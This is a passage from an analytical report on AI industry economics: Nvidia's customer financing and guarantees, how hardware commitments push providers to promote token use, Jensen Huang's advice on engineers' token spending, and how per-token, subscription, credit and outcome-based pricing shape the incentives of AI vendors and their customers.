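The guarantee of OpenAI's rent is larger and could cost Nvidia up to $105 billion. The first part takes effect only in the year to January 2029, and the exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. At a 70% gross margin, one generation of chips there would earn Nvidia $105 billion to $140 billion in gross profit, enough to cover the largest possible payout. The deal looks much worse for Nvidia if OpenAI fails before buying a full generation.

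Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, according to Fortune (2026). Those investments would lose value in the same conditions that would reduce its sales and trigger its guarantees. Colette Kress, its finance chief and now its interim chief executive, has argued that only a shortage of computing power limits these developers' growth. The risks are small if she is right, but otherwise Nvidia could take several of these losses at once while it still owes suppliers for parts.

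As a rough test, suppose Nvidia wrote off a tenth of its supply commitments, lost its entire investment in AI developers and paid the maximum on all its guarantees, including $3.5 billion for AI clouds' leases. The total would be just under $200 billion, a little less than a year of operating profit at the April 2026 quarter's rate. Nvidia would probably pay out on the guarantees over many years, but a long slump could also reduce its profits further and leave more than a tenth of the parts unsold.

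Nvidia could probably survive a slump that ruined many of its customers. Its shareholders are more exposed, because the share price depends on sales that Nvidia hasn't made yet. Some shareholders have already taken their profit, though. The company paid out $28.1 billion in share buybacks and dividends in the October quarter, and the recipients will keep that money even if Nvidia later takes write-offs.

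## How hardware commitments push AI companies and employers towards more use

Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers have to decide how much computing to buy before they know how much customers will use. If they expect rapid growth, they order chips and sign long contracts. They owe payments whether or not the growth comes, and they need token sales to cover them, so they have a reason to promote heavier use. If use rises, they can cite the increase to justify ordering more.

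Feedback of this kind can fade out or build on itself, depending on how strong each step is. As an invented example, suppose an extra $1 of hardware commitments leads providers to promote AI hard enough to raise token sales by 10 cents, and each extra $1 of sales leads them to commit another $3 to hardware. The original dollar then leads to 30 cents of new commitments, which lead to another 9 cents, and so on, for a total of $1.43. If promotion raised sales by 30 cents instead, the total would be $10. At 34 cents, commitments would keep growing until something else stopped them.

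### From forecasts to fixed payments

Some of the most optimistic forecasts come from sellers. Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won't be enough*, reports that Huang told Nvidia's conference in March that he saw at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027 and expected supply to fall short. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has forecast that the industry will earn a trillion dollars from AI use by 2030, which Huang called "very conservative".

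Buyers are spending as though they expect growth on this scale. The trade publication CFO Dive reports that Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by $15 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Software Strategies Blog cites an estimate by the bank Citi that in mid-2026 the largest cloud companies had about $1.7 trillion of signed orders still to deliver, 151% more than a year earlier. Cloud companies treat these orders as future revenue, part of which AI developers will have to pay.

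Cloud companies have also signed data-centre leases. In February, Fortune reported a finding by Moody's that five large technology companies had agreed to about $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun and did not yet have to appear on their balance sheets.

A contract creates less pressure if the buyer can cancel it, postpone it or pass the computing on to someone else. If companies came to expect slower growth, they would stop placing new orders but still owe payments on the old ones. They would therefore feel the most pressure to find extra sales just after they stopped expecting rapid growth.

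### How much use would cover the cost

Gartner (2026), a research company, forecast in May that the world would spend $1.43 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and $33 billion on AI models, a ratio of 44 to one. This ratio exaggerates the gap between infrastructure spending and the revenue it brings in, because infrastructure lasts for several years and customers also pay for models indirectly when they buy AI software and services.

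Gartner analyst Will Sommer told The Verge in April that AI companies would need nearly $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2029 to pay for their data centres and match past returns, according to Tangermann. Sommer estimated that with a 10% profit margin on each token, token use would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030.

The table compares this with two other figures. Sommer told CIO Dive in July that the world was using about 300 trillion tokens a day and that use was growing by 500–600% a year. Goldman Sachs forecasts that use will reach 120 quadrillion tokens a month in 2030.

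| Figure | Growth over four years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by 2030, according to Gartner | 50,000–100,000 times | 15–18 times |
| Gartner's July growth rate, if it continued | 1,300–2,400 times | 6–7 times |
| Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2026 to 2030 | 24 times | 2.2 times |

Gartner's multiple is hard to reconcile with its own revenue target. If token use grew 50,000-fold from July's level and brought in $2 trillion a year, the average price would be about 0.04 cents per million tokens. Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic 56 cents per million tokens in October. Even if the $2 trillion were profit, at a 10% margin the price would still be below half a cent.

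At 56 cents, token use would have to grow only about 33-fold from July's level to bring in $2 trillion a year. That would take around two years at the growth rate Gartner reported, or three if prices halved every year. Under Goldman Sachs' slower forecast, the average price would have to rise to $1.39 to bring in as much. The industry's ability to meet its payments therefore depends heavily on price, and the 50,000-fold figure shouldn't be taken as a minimum.

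### Why idle capacity rewards promotion

Suppose a provider rents computing only when customers need it, and pays 60 cents for the computing behind each dollar of tokens it sells. It keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales. If the provider has instead committed to renting a fixed amount of computing and some of it is idle, it owes the rent anyway, so it keeps almost the whole dollar. It can then afford to spend far more on discounts, free credits and sales staff to win the same customer.

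An employer that has promised a provider a minimum annual spend faces a similar incentive. Until it reaches the minimum, using more tokens doesn't raise its bill, so its managers have little reason to ration them.

Gartner observed in July that as customers' spending depends more on use, providers face growing pressure to show "real adoption, sustained use and durable margins". The autumn price cuts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's small models fit this account, since lower prices can attract more use, but competition would also explain them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models use fewer tokens at ordinary settings, which is evidence against a simple push for volume.

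An AI developer can also use idle chips to train new models or run experiments. It is therefore under less pressure to find customers at once, although it still needs money to pay the rent on the chips. A neocloud that doesn't develop models has to find another customer to rent them.

Employers can also refuse to use more, as Uber did when it capped spending. The internal leaderboards that promoted AI use came mostly from employers themselves, so they are weak evidence that hardware commitments caused tokenmaxxing.

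### When reported use supports new orders

Token counts are a poor basis for deciding how much hardware to buy. Sun (2026) warns in the Gartner research note *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标* that AI vendors increasingly cite token counts as a sign of scale, adoption and market leadership, though they are a poor guide to business value or efficiency.

Alphabet had better evidence when it raised its spending plans. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had grown 82% in a year to $24.8 billion, and Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said demand still exceeded capacity. That revenue shows customers were willing to pay, but some of them are AI developers spending investors' money, so cloud revenue can grow before businesses and consumers pay enough to support it.

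Investors can stop this cycle by refusing to fund more construction. Alphabet's shares fell about 7% after it raised its spending plans, according to CFO Dive. Alphabet earns enough to ignore such a drop for some time, but a company that depends on new loans can't.

On its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia described much the same feedback as a "positive virtuous cycle" in which more computing produces better models, which increase adoption and profits. Token sales would grow at first whether better models or heavy promotion attracted customers. Renewals after discounts end would be a better test than early sales, since customers have less reason to keep paying for a tool that isn't useful.

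### When suppliers finance their customers

In vendor financing, a seller lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts. This can keep orders growing even when customers couldn't pay from their own funds.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The table compares this with an ordinary sale.

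| | Customer uses its own money | Financed customer succeeds | Financed customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales the chip maker records | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Cost of making the chips | $2.5bn | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Cash received, less cash invested | $10bn | $0 | $0 |
| Final value of the investment | – | $10bn | $0 |
| Chip maker's gain or loss | +$7.5bn | +$7.5bn | −$2.5bn |

The chip maker records the same sales in all three cases, so readers can't tell from its revenue in the year of the sale whether customers could have paid for the chips themselves. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses much less than the $10 billion it invested, because it made most of that back in profit on the chips. A seller with high margins can therefore afford to finance risky customers. But if chips are scarce and another customer would have paid cash for the same ones, financing a developer that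 fails costs the chip maker the full $10 billion.

Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment in the late 1990s, shows how such lending can go wrong. Young telephone companies were building networks faster than they could raise money, and Lucent competed for their orders partly by offering credit. By 2000 it had committed about $8 billion to customer financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

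One of these customers was Winstar, which used radio links to provide internet and telephone service to office buildings. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to take equipment well before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report higher revenue. The court ordered Lucent to return a $188 million loan repayment, with interest, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

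Winstar's purchases were a poor guide to demand because Lucent, its lender, had influenced their size and timing. Lucent also lost money on its loans when it lost the borrowers' future orders.

### Nvidia's investments and guarantees

In its best-known arrangement of this kind, Nvidia said in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI brought new data centres into use. Nvidia described the partnership as covering at least 10 gigawatts of its systems. In February 2026 it agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead.

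Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Under the same agreements, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would therefore receive some of its investment back as chip sales, though Anthropic committed to spend three times the maximum Nvidia agreed to invest.

The table draws on Nvidia (2026), the company's report for the quarter to July. It combines all of Nvidia's private investments, so it doesn't show payments to OpenAI and Anthropic separately.

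| Arrangement | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Net additions to private shareholdings, February to July 2026 | $31.0bn | Already invested |
| Further investments promised | $25bn | Subject to contingencies; $18bn due by January 2027 |
| Computing rented from AI clouds | Up to $36bn | The clouds buy Nvidia's products and can sell the capacity to others |
| Data-centre leases intended for third parties | $20bn | Nvidia expects to transfer the leases |
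| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | Up to $3.5bn | Nvidia pays if the clouds default |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus | Up to $105bn | The campus must use Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions |

Without the Ohio guarantees, the outstanding promises come to $84.5 billion, or 28% of Nvidia's revenue in the four quarters to July, which is similar to Lucent's share. Including the guarantees raises the share to 63%, although those obligations start later and cover many years. Some of the promised investments are in companies that may not be customers. Nvidia earns far more than Lucent did, so it can absorb larger losses, but the financing is no longer small relative to its sales.

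Investment in shares can ease the pressure to sell tokens, while a guarantee can add to it. OpenAI doesn't have to repay the money Nvidia invested in its shares, so that money can help it survive a period of weak sales. A guarantee helps OpenAI sign a long lease that it might not otherwise get, and OpenAI then has to pay the rent.

Nvidia also gains when the companies it owns shares in rise in value. It recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shareholdings in the first half of its financial year, 17% of its profit before tax. Not all of these companies are AI developers, but optimism about AI can raise both Nvidia's sales and the reported value of its investments.

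Critics call these arrangements circular because Nvidia's money can return to it as revenue. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia replied that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. Huang argued that the investments widened the use of Nvidia's software and would bring large returns.

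The first part of that reply has become less convincing. Nvidia's net additions to its private shareholdings were 1% of revenue in the six months to July 2025 and 17% in the same period of 2026. Even if all that money had come back as chip purchases, it would not account for most of its sales. OpenAI and Anthropic also have many paying customers that Nvidia didn't finance, and those payments are what would eventually justify the investments.

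Nvidia may be investing more to steer demand towards its own chips than to create it. If buyers are already waiting for chips, Nvidia doesn't need to finance customers to sell what it can make. But Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and requiring a campus to use Nvidia's systems keeps rivals out for years. That motive would make the financing less like Lucent's, but Nvidia would still be exposed if token sales disappointed.

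### Jensen Huang's advice to employers

In March 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that an engineer earning $500,000 should use at least $250,000 of tokens a year. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"* reports that he compared an engineer who used few tokens to a chip designer choosing paper and pencil over design software. He told Nvidia's conference that he could imagine giving the company's own engineers tokens worth about half their base pay so they could be "amplified 10 times".

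The comparison with chip design software is a good argument for giving engineers AI tools but a weak one for setting a minimum spend. A manager would worry about a chip designer who refused to use the software, but wouldn't judge the other designers by how much their software cost.

Huang also had an obvious interest in the advice. Suppose a provider uses only Nvidia's chips and has a 40% gross margin, and chips account for six elevenths of its computing costs, as in the earlier example of a fully used cluster. Selling $250,000 of tokens would then lead to about $82,000 of chip purchases and $61,000 of gross profit for Nvidia.

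Huang stood to gain whether or not his advice was sound, so an employer can learn little from the fact that he gave it. His interest doesn't make the advice wrong, though. Whether it is right depends on how much more an engineer produces with the extra tokens.

Suppose an engineer uses $5,000 of tokens a year and produces work worth $500,000. The table shows what would happen if the engineer used $250,000 of tokens instead, under different assumptions about the benefit of each doubling in token use. The last row uses the benefit implied by Jellyfish's finding that the heaviest users produced twice as much with ten times the resources.

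| Extra output from each doubling | Value of the work at $250,000 | Employer's gain or loss from the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $659,000 | −$86,000 |
| 10% | $856,000 | +$111,000 |
| 23% | $1,623,000 | +$878,000 |

Huang's advice would be good in the last two rows. But the 23% figure comes from a correlation and may be too high. At 10%, the employer would gain most by spending about $104,000, which would leave it $49,000 better off than spending $250,000. Huang could therefore be right that $5,000 is too little, even if the $250,000 he recommends is far too much.

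Most companies spend very little by his standard. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports yearly AI spending per employee among Ramp's customers. The table compares those figures with Uber's limit and with OpenAI's own use, which it reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

| Company or person | AI spending per person per year |
|---|---|
| Median Ramp customer | $136 |
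| Ramp customer at the 90th percentile | About $7,300 |
| Uber's limit for each coding tool | $18,000 |
| Ramp customer at the 99th percentile | Almost $90,000 |
| Huang's minimum for a $500,000 engineer | $250,000 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, at list prices | About $600,000 |

The Ramp figures cover all employees, so engineers at those companies probably use more. The OpenAI figure assumes 250 working days at $2,400 a day. OpenAI supplies its own tokens and doesn't pay list prices, so heavy use costs it less than other employers. Its researchers also work on AI itself, where the benefits may be unusually large.

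Gartner forecast in June that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The forecast is based on a global average salary of $2,000 a month, according to a CIO.com article quoted in beSpacific's *AI coding token costs are on track to rival human payroll*. Spending just over $24,000 a year on tokens per developer would therefore fulfil the forecast, and that is less than a tenth of Huang's minimum.

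### Limits on use while chips are scarce

A provider without spare computing capacity has little reason to promote heavy use, especially by customers who pay a flat fee. Suppose a million tokens cost 10 cents to produce and another customer is waiting to buy them for $1. If a flat-fee subscriber uses them instead, the provider loses that $1 of revenue, whereas the same use would cost it only 10 cents if the machines were otherwise idle.

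This helps explain why Anthropic decided in April to stop subscribers from running OpenClaw on flat-fee plans. Tangermann reports that users could still run it if they paid by the token, so Anthropic kept the revenue from those willing to pay for the extra use.

When computing capacity is scarce, a provider also has a reason to use fewer tokens on each task, so hardware costs can discourage heavier use as well as encourage it. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told The Verge that AI companies want people to generate more tokens but must either absorb the cost or charge customers for it. Investors' money lets them absorb it for a while.

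The two pressures can follow one another because new computing capacity takes years to arrive. Suppose a provider has 150 customers but can serve only 100. It expects the number of customers to double every year, so it orders enough capacity to serve 600 in two years. If the number grows by only 50% a year, the provider will have about 338 customers when the machines are ready, and 44% of its capacity will be idle.

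Such a provider would have good reason to ration tokens when it placed the order and to encourage their use two years later. So even an accurate report of a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence that customers will use all the capacity of data centres such as OpenAI's Ohio campus, which isn't due to open before 2028.

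## Subscriptions, credits and payment for results

A provider profits from padding only when customers pay for the extra tokens, as they do under per-token pricing but not under a flat subscription. Some vendors sell prepaid credits, which customers spend as they use the service. A few use outcome-based pricing and charge only when they deliver an agreed result.

| Contract | What the provider gains from | Who bears the cost of a long or failed task | How the provider can game it | How the customer can game it |
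|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | More tokens | The customer | Pad answers or overstate the count | Little scope |
| Subscription | Customers who pay but use little | The provider, up to the usage limit | Shorten reasoning, use a weaker model or tighten limits | Share an account or run agents all day |
| Prepaid credits | Credits sold, including any that expire | The customer, unless each task has a fixed price in credits | Raise the number of credits a task needs | Pack a big job into a task with a fixed price |
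| Outcome-based | Results that meet the definition | The provider, though the customer still has the unsolved problem | Count doubtful results or avoid hard cases | Send only hard cases, or deny that a result was good |

### One task under each contract

Suppose an attempt at a task costs the provider $0.20 in computing and succeeds 60% of the time. Padding adds $0.10 to the cost and doesn't make success more likely.

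| Contract | Customer pays per attempt | Provider's profit | Profit with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, at a 50% markup on cost | $0.30, or $0.45 with padding | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Subscription, with a fee that works out at $0.30 per attempt | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0 |
| Credits worth $0.30 for each attempt, whatever its length | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0 |
| $0.60 for each success | $0.36 on average | $0.16 | $0.06 |

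Credits that follow the token count belong in the top row, as would the price per character described earlier.

When the customer pays for successes, the provider profits from spending another $0.10 on computing only if it raises the success rate by at least about 17 percentage points. This deters padding, but it also deters some useful work. Suppose a success is worth $3 to the customer and the extra computing would raise the success rate by 10 points. The customer would gain an average of $0.30 in value per attempt, but the provider would collect only $0.06 more, so it would not spend the $0.10. A provider charging by the token would spend it, and the customer would pay $0.15 for the extra $0.30 in value.

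The contracts also attract different customers. At a 60% success rate, per-token pricing costs the customer an average of $0.50 per success, 10 cents less than paying for results. At a 40% success rate, it costs $0.75, which is 15 cents more. Customers who know their own success rates would therefore pay by the token for easy work and by the result for hard work. The provider could be left with mostly hard tasks on its pay-for-results contracts, and it loses money on those if fewer than a third of attempts succeed.

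### Agents on flat-fee plans

*Anthropic OpenClaw billing raises AI cost questions* compares AI subscriptions to gym memberships, which work because many members rarely go. Agents undermine this arrangement because they can run all day.

Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month and make 80 attempts, and each subscriber's attempts cost the provider $16. The provider makes a monthly profit of $400. A subscriber who leaves an agent running might make 1,000 attempts, which would cost the provider $200. If three of the 100 did this, the profit would become a loss of $152. If ten did, the fee would have to be $34.40 for the provider to break even. But the other 90 could buy their 80 attempts by the token for $24, and if they left, the fee would have to rise to $200.

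On 4 April, Anthropic excluded OpenClaw and other outside agents from its flat-fee plans in response to this problem. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such tools put "an outsized strain" on its systems. Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit, usually equal to a month's subscription. According to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026), subscribers could spend the credit on outside products, but it expired 90 days after they claimed it.

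Outside agents may also cost more to serve than Anthropic's own. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that Anthropic designed Claude Code to reuse as much stored text as possible. In the bill worked out earlier, a coding task cost $2.30 with the cache discount and about $13.40 without it. When a program uses the cache badly, the customer bears the extra cost if they pay by the token, but the provider bears it if they have a subscription.

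In May, Anthropic revised the April exclusion, announcing that subscribers could use outside agents on their plans again, but with a separate monthly credit. Zed, which makes a code editor, listed the credits as $20 to $200, depending on the plan. Many users objected. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered new business customers two months' free use of Codex.

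Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that use through outside apps still draws on ordinary subscription limits. In October the company added monthly credits for its per-token service to several subscription plans, but did not change how it counts subscription use. OpenClaw describes running Claude through Claude Code's command-line program, which draws on the subscription limits. But Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still bars outside developers from routing a user's requests through that user's individual subscription. Whether a subscriber can use an outside tool without paying extra therefore depends on how the tool connects to Claude.

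Anthropic had planned to sell Fable 5, its most expensive model, only by the token because it was short of computing capacity. From 20 July it instead included the model in its Max and Team Premium plans, with lower limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. Providers may want heavy users to pay by the token, but they risk losing those users to a rival that still offers a flat fee.

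### GitHub Copilot's change to credits

Until June, GitHub Copilot's paid plans included a number of "premium requests". GitHub (2026) explains that a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount. Users therefore gained by putting as much work as possible into each request, and GitHub absorbed much of the cost.

On 1 June, GitHub replaced the requests with credits that customers spend on input, cached input and output tokens, at published rates for each model. Plan prices stayed the same, and each plan now includes credits equal to its price, so the $10 Pro plan includes $10 of credits. Short code suggestions that appear as the programmer types remain free. Customers on annual individual plans can keep the old system until their plan ends, though some models now use up more requests than before.

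Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) reports that some users went through a month's credits in less than a day. At the prices in the worked bill, $10 would pay for about four average tasks with GPT-6 Astra or nine with Claude Fable 5.2, but the engineer in that bill completed almost 11 a day. Copilot may use more or fewer tokens than Claude Code, but an allowance of this size clearly wasn't meant to cover constant use of an agent.

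Businesses felt the full effect later because GitHub gave existing customers extra credits until the end of August. Those on the $19 plan received $30 of credits per employee. A company that used exactly $30 of credits per employee each month would have paid $19 per employee in August and $30 in September, 58% more for the same work.

GitHub also lets a company pool its employees' credits. If two people are on the $19 plan and one uses $5 of credits while the other uses $33, their combined allowance covers both. Without pooling, the company would waste $14 of credits and pay $14 for extra use. Managers can set budgets for each user or department, and they can block further use when the pool runs out instead of paying for more.

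The new system removes GitHub's reason to restrict heavy users, as the company points out. It also gives GitHub a reason to welcome use that it used to subsidise. Previously, users who ran out of premium requests could continue with a cheaper model, but users who run out of credits must now buy more or wait.

### What a credit buys

Providers can also make money from credits that customers don't use. According to Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles*, subscribers can buy $50 of credits for $45, $250 for $200 or $1,000 for $700. A customer who buys the largest bundle saves money only by using more than 70% of it. Unused credits matter more from 7 December 2026, because Anthropic says credits bought from that date will generally expire after 12 months, and it doesn't refund credits when a customer cancels. Like a promised minimum spend, credits that are about to expire encourage low-value use, because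 using them costs the customer nothing extra.

a16z, a venture-capital firm, argues that applications should sell credits for recognisable pieces of work, such as fixing a small bug or reviewing a contract. Its survey of 50 technical buyers of AI found that 27 preferred such credits and 14 preferred tokens. A support manager can estimate how many conversations a company will handle more easily than how many tokens an agent will use on them. The firm criticises credits that merely rename tokens, because they hide the meter without making the bill easier to predict.

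The argument also suits a16z's interests as an investor in AI companies. a16z acknowledges that credits can protect an application's profit margins, and that an application may keep part of the savings when models become cheaper. A buyer who pays by the token would get more of those savings if the application passed on the model provider's prices.

Fixed prices for work can also lose the seller money. Clay, which sells software for sales teams, set its credit prices too low for one group of customers in 2022 and served them at a loss for years. It now charges fixed amounts for most work but passes on the token cost of its most unpredictable reasoning models without a markup. Customers pay more when these models reason for longer, but Clay earns nothing from the extra tokens.

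### Payment for results in customer service

Customer service has the clearest working examples of outcome-based pricing. Sellers can count the conversations that end without a human agent stepping in, and their customers know roughly what an employee would have cost.

The definitions in the table come from Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, and Zendesk. Fin is an AI agent that works with customer-service software from Intercom and other companies. The Zendesk price is a starting price from IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents*, which describes Zendesk's 2025 plans.

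| Seller | Price per resolution | What counts as a resolution | If the person stops replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | The person confirms that the answer helped, or asks for nothing more | Counts, but Fin cancels the charge if the person returns for more help |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | At least two turns, no negative final feedback, and no transfer to a human unless the feedback is positive | Counts after two hours in a text chat or ten minutes on a call |
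| HubSpot | $0.50 | The agent shares a source or takes an action, and the person doesn't ask for a human | Counts after 72 hours |
| Zendesk | From $1.50 | The agent handles the request without a human | Counts after 72 hours if an AI check approves the answer |

HubSpot adopted this pricing on 14 April 2026, replacing a charge of $1.00 per conversation. HubSpot says its agent resolves 65% of conversations, so the average charge fell to about 33 cents per conversation. The company would need about three times as many conversations to earn the same revenue. Because customers received a large price cut along with the new contract, a rise in use would not show whether they liked the lower price or the new terms.

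Salesforce introduced its $2 price for results in July, alongside older plans that charge $2 for every conversation or 10 cents for each ordinary action an agent takes. Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70% of inquiries on the company's own help site. At that rate, paying for results would cost an average of $1.40 per conversation, less than the $2 flat charge. Paying by the action would be cheaper than either if the agent averaged fewer than 14 actions per conversation.

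Both resolution rates come from the sellers, who also define what counts as a resolution. Salesforce has agreed to buy Fin, which would leave customers with one fewer independent seller to compare.

### When silence counts as success

All four sellers can charge for a conversation even if the person never says the problem is solved. Someone may stop replying because the answer worked or because it was useless. Sher confirms that Fin charges when a frustrated customer leaves. A Salesforce executive told Martin that the company can't see why a person closes a tab or what they do next.

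A seller paid per resolution gains nothing by padding its output, but it can gain by making people give up if those cases count as resolved. Suppose 100 people contact a business whose AI agent costs $1 per resolution. The agent solves 50 problems, 15 people give up and are counted as resolved, and 35 ask for a human. The business pays $65, or $1.30 for each problem solved. If the agent made it harder to reach a human and ten more people gave up, the bill would rise to $75 with no more problems solved.

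The sellers offer some protections against this. Fin doesn't charge when it detects frustration and passes the person to an employee, and Salesforce offers full transcripts if a customer disputes a bill. But Sher also says that when Fin is set to collect more information before a transfer, the business still pays if someone asks for a human and gives up at that stage.

Zendesk charges only for "verified" resolutions, where further signals indicate that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. This should exclude some of the people who gave up, although Zendesk's own system does the checking. Since May, Zendesk's dashboard has also counted "contained" resolutions, where the person didn't need a human but the system could not verify success (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). If an agent has 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, its reported success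 rate rises from 40% to 60%, while the bill stays the same. The billing rule is sensible, but a manager who relies on the reported rate could think the agent has improved.

In Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a customer complained in May 2024 that its bot had recorded about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false. The customer expected to pay over $10,000 a year more for a bot it had not changed. This is one complaint about an older version, but it shows how much a customer's bill can depend on the definition of a resolution.

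### Who gets credit for the result

Outcome-based pricing is harder when several people or programs contribute to the outcome. HubSpot can count a conversation as resolved even if an employee steps in to finish it, as long as the customer didn't ask for a human. Fin charges $0.99 when it completes a set procedure that ends by passing the conversation to an employee. The business then pays for both the agent and the employee, though the agent may have saved the employee time.

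Sales work creates a more direct conflict of interest. Fin charges $9.99 for each potential buyer it classifies as meeting the business's criteria and $0.99 for each it classifies as not meeting them. The vendor therefore earns about ten times as much when Fin wrongly accepts a buyer as when it correctly rejects one. The business writes the criteria and can inspect the conversations, which limits the problem, but it may discover a bad lead only after an employee has spent time on it.

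Even a success can be worth less than it seems. Someone who asks an agent about opening hours might otherwise have found them on the website. The agent's seller would still count the answer as a result, although it saved the business no staff time.

### Easy cases and work without a clear result

A fixed price for each success encourages providers to choose easy tasks. In the invented example, an attempt costs the provider $0.20 and a success pays $0.60, so a task with a 25% chance of success loses the provider $0.05 on average. The customer might still want the attempt, because if success is worth $3 to them, a 25% chance of it is worth $0.75.

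HubSpot's agent passes conversations to an employee when its confidence is low. This may be best for the customer, who would otherwise get a bad answer first, but it can make the savings from using the agent look larger than they are. Suppose half of a business's inquiries cost $2 each for an employee to handle, and the other half cost $8. The average is $5, so a manager might think that paying an agent $1 per inquiry saves $4. But if the agent handles only the $2 inquiries, it saves $1 on each.

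A seller could charge more for harder work. Sierra says in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that it agrees on criteria with the customer for each type of outcome, and acknowledges that some issues would otherwise need a 20-minute call with a specialist. Pricing more types of outcome separately makes the prices fairer but gives the two sides more to argue about. Sierra sells outcome-based contracts and has an interest in presenting them as simple, yet it recommends charging by the conversation when an agent only greets people or directs them to the right department.

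Strategy reports and open-ended research are harder still, because their value may depend on decisions the customer makes months later. Code can pass its tests and still be difficult to maintain. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research expects haggling over definitions and asks who will audit the value. The reverse auction described earlier would face the same difficulty.

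### OpenAI's aim to stop counting tokens

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that she wanted to get "away from token-counting" and have business customers pay only for completed work, Roytburg reports. In July she had proposed that businesses judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar" instead of the cost of a token. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) presents that proposal as a response to customers who were moving work to cheaper models and asking for clearer returns.

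Charging per success would give OpenAI a reason to use fewer tokens and could also protect its revenue as token prices fall. Suppose the computing cost of the hypothetical task falls from $0.20 to $0.10. With a 50% markup on cost, the provider's profit falls from $0.10 to $0.05. At $0.60 per success, its profit rises from $0.16 to $0.26. Customers would share the saving only if competition lowered the price per success.

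Friar was describing a wish, and OpenAI still listed GPT-6 Astra's prices by the token in November. To charge for completed work, the company would need to agree with each customer on what counts as complete. That is easier for an agent that handles refunds than for a general model that customers use for thousands of different tasks.

### How common each model is

Outcome-based pricing remains rare. Orb's *42 AI pricing statistics* gives results from Orb's 2026 study of 80 companies that sell AI agents, and from a broader 2025 survey of software companies by the investment firm High Alpha. Orb sells billing software for usage-based and mixed pricing, so it benefits if companies believe these pricing models are becoming standard.

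| Pricing model | Sellers of AI agents that use it at all (Orb) | Software companies that charge for AI, by main model (High Alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | 71.3% | 53% |
| Usage-based | 91.3% | 11% |
| Hybrid | 95% | 31% |
| Outcome-based | 3.8% | 5% |

The surveys differ so much partly because Orb counts a company once for every pricing model it uses, while High Alpha puts each company in a single category. Orb's 3.8% represents three companies, so the fall from 4.5% in its 2025 study means little. Both surveys count companies, not revenue, and a few large sellers could make the shares of revenue quite different. Orb's article gives no separate figure for prepaid credits.

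A hybrid contract combines at least two ways of charging, often a subscription with an allowance and a price for usage beyond it. The provider's incentive then changes during the month. Suppose a $30 plan includes $30 of tokens, and each attempt in the invented example uses $0.30 of them, or $0.45 with padding. A customer who makes 60 attempts stays within the allowance either way, so padding costs the provider $6 and brings in no extra revenue. For a customer who makes 100 attempts, padding would add $15 to the bill and $5 to the provider's profit.

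A business on such a plan could check for padding by comparing the tokens used for similar tasks before and after its allowance runs out. A clear increase would be a reason to ask the provider why.
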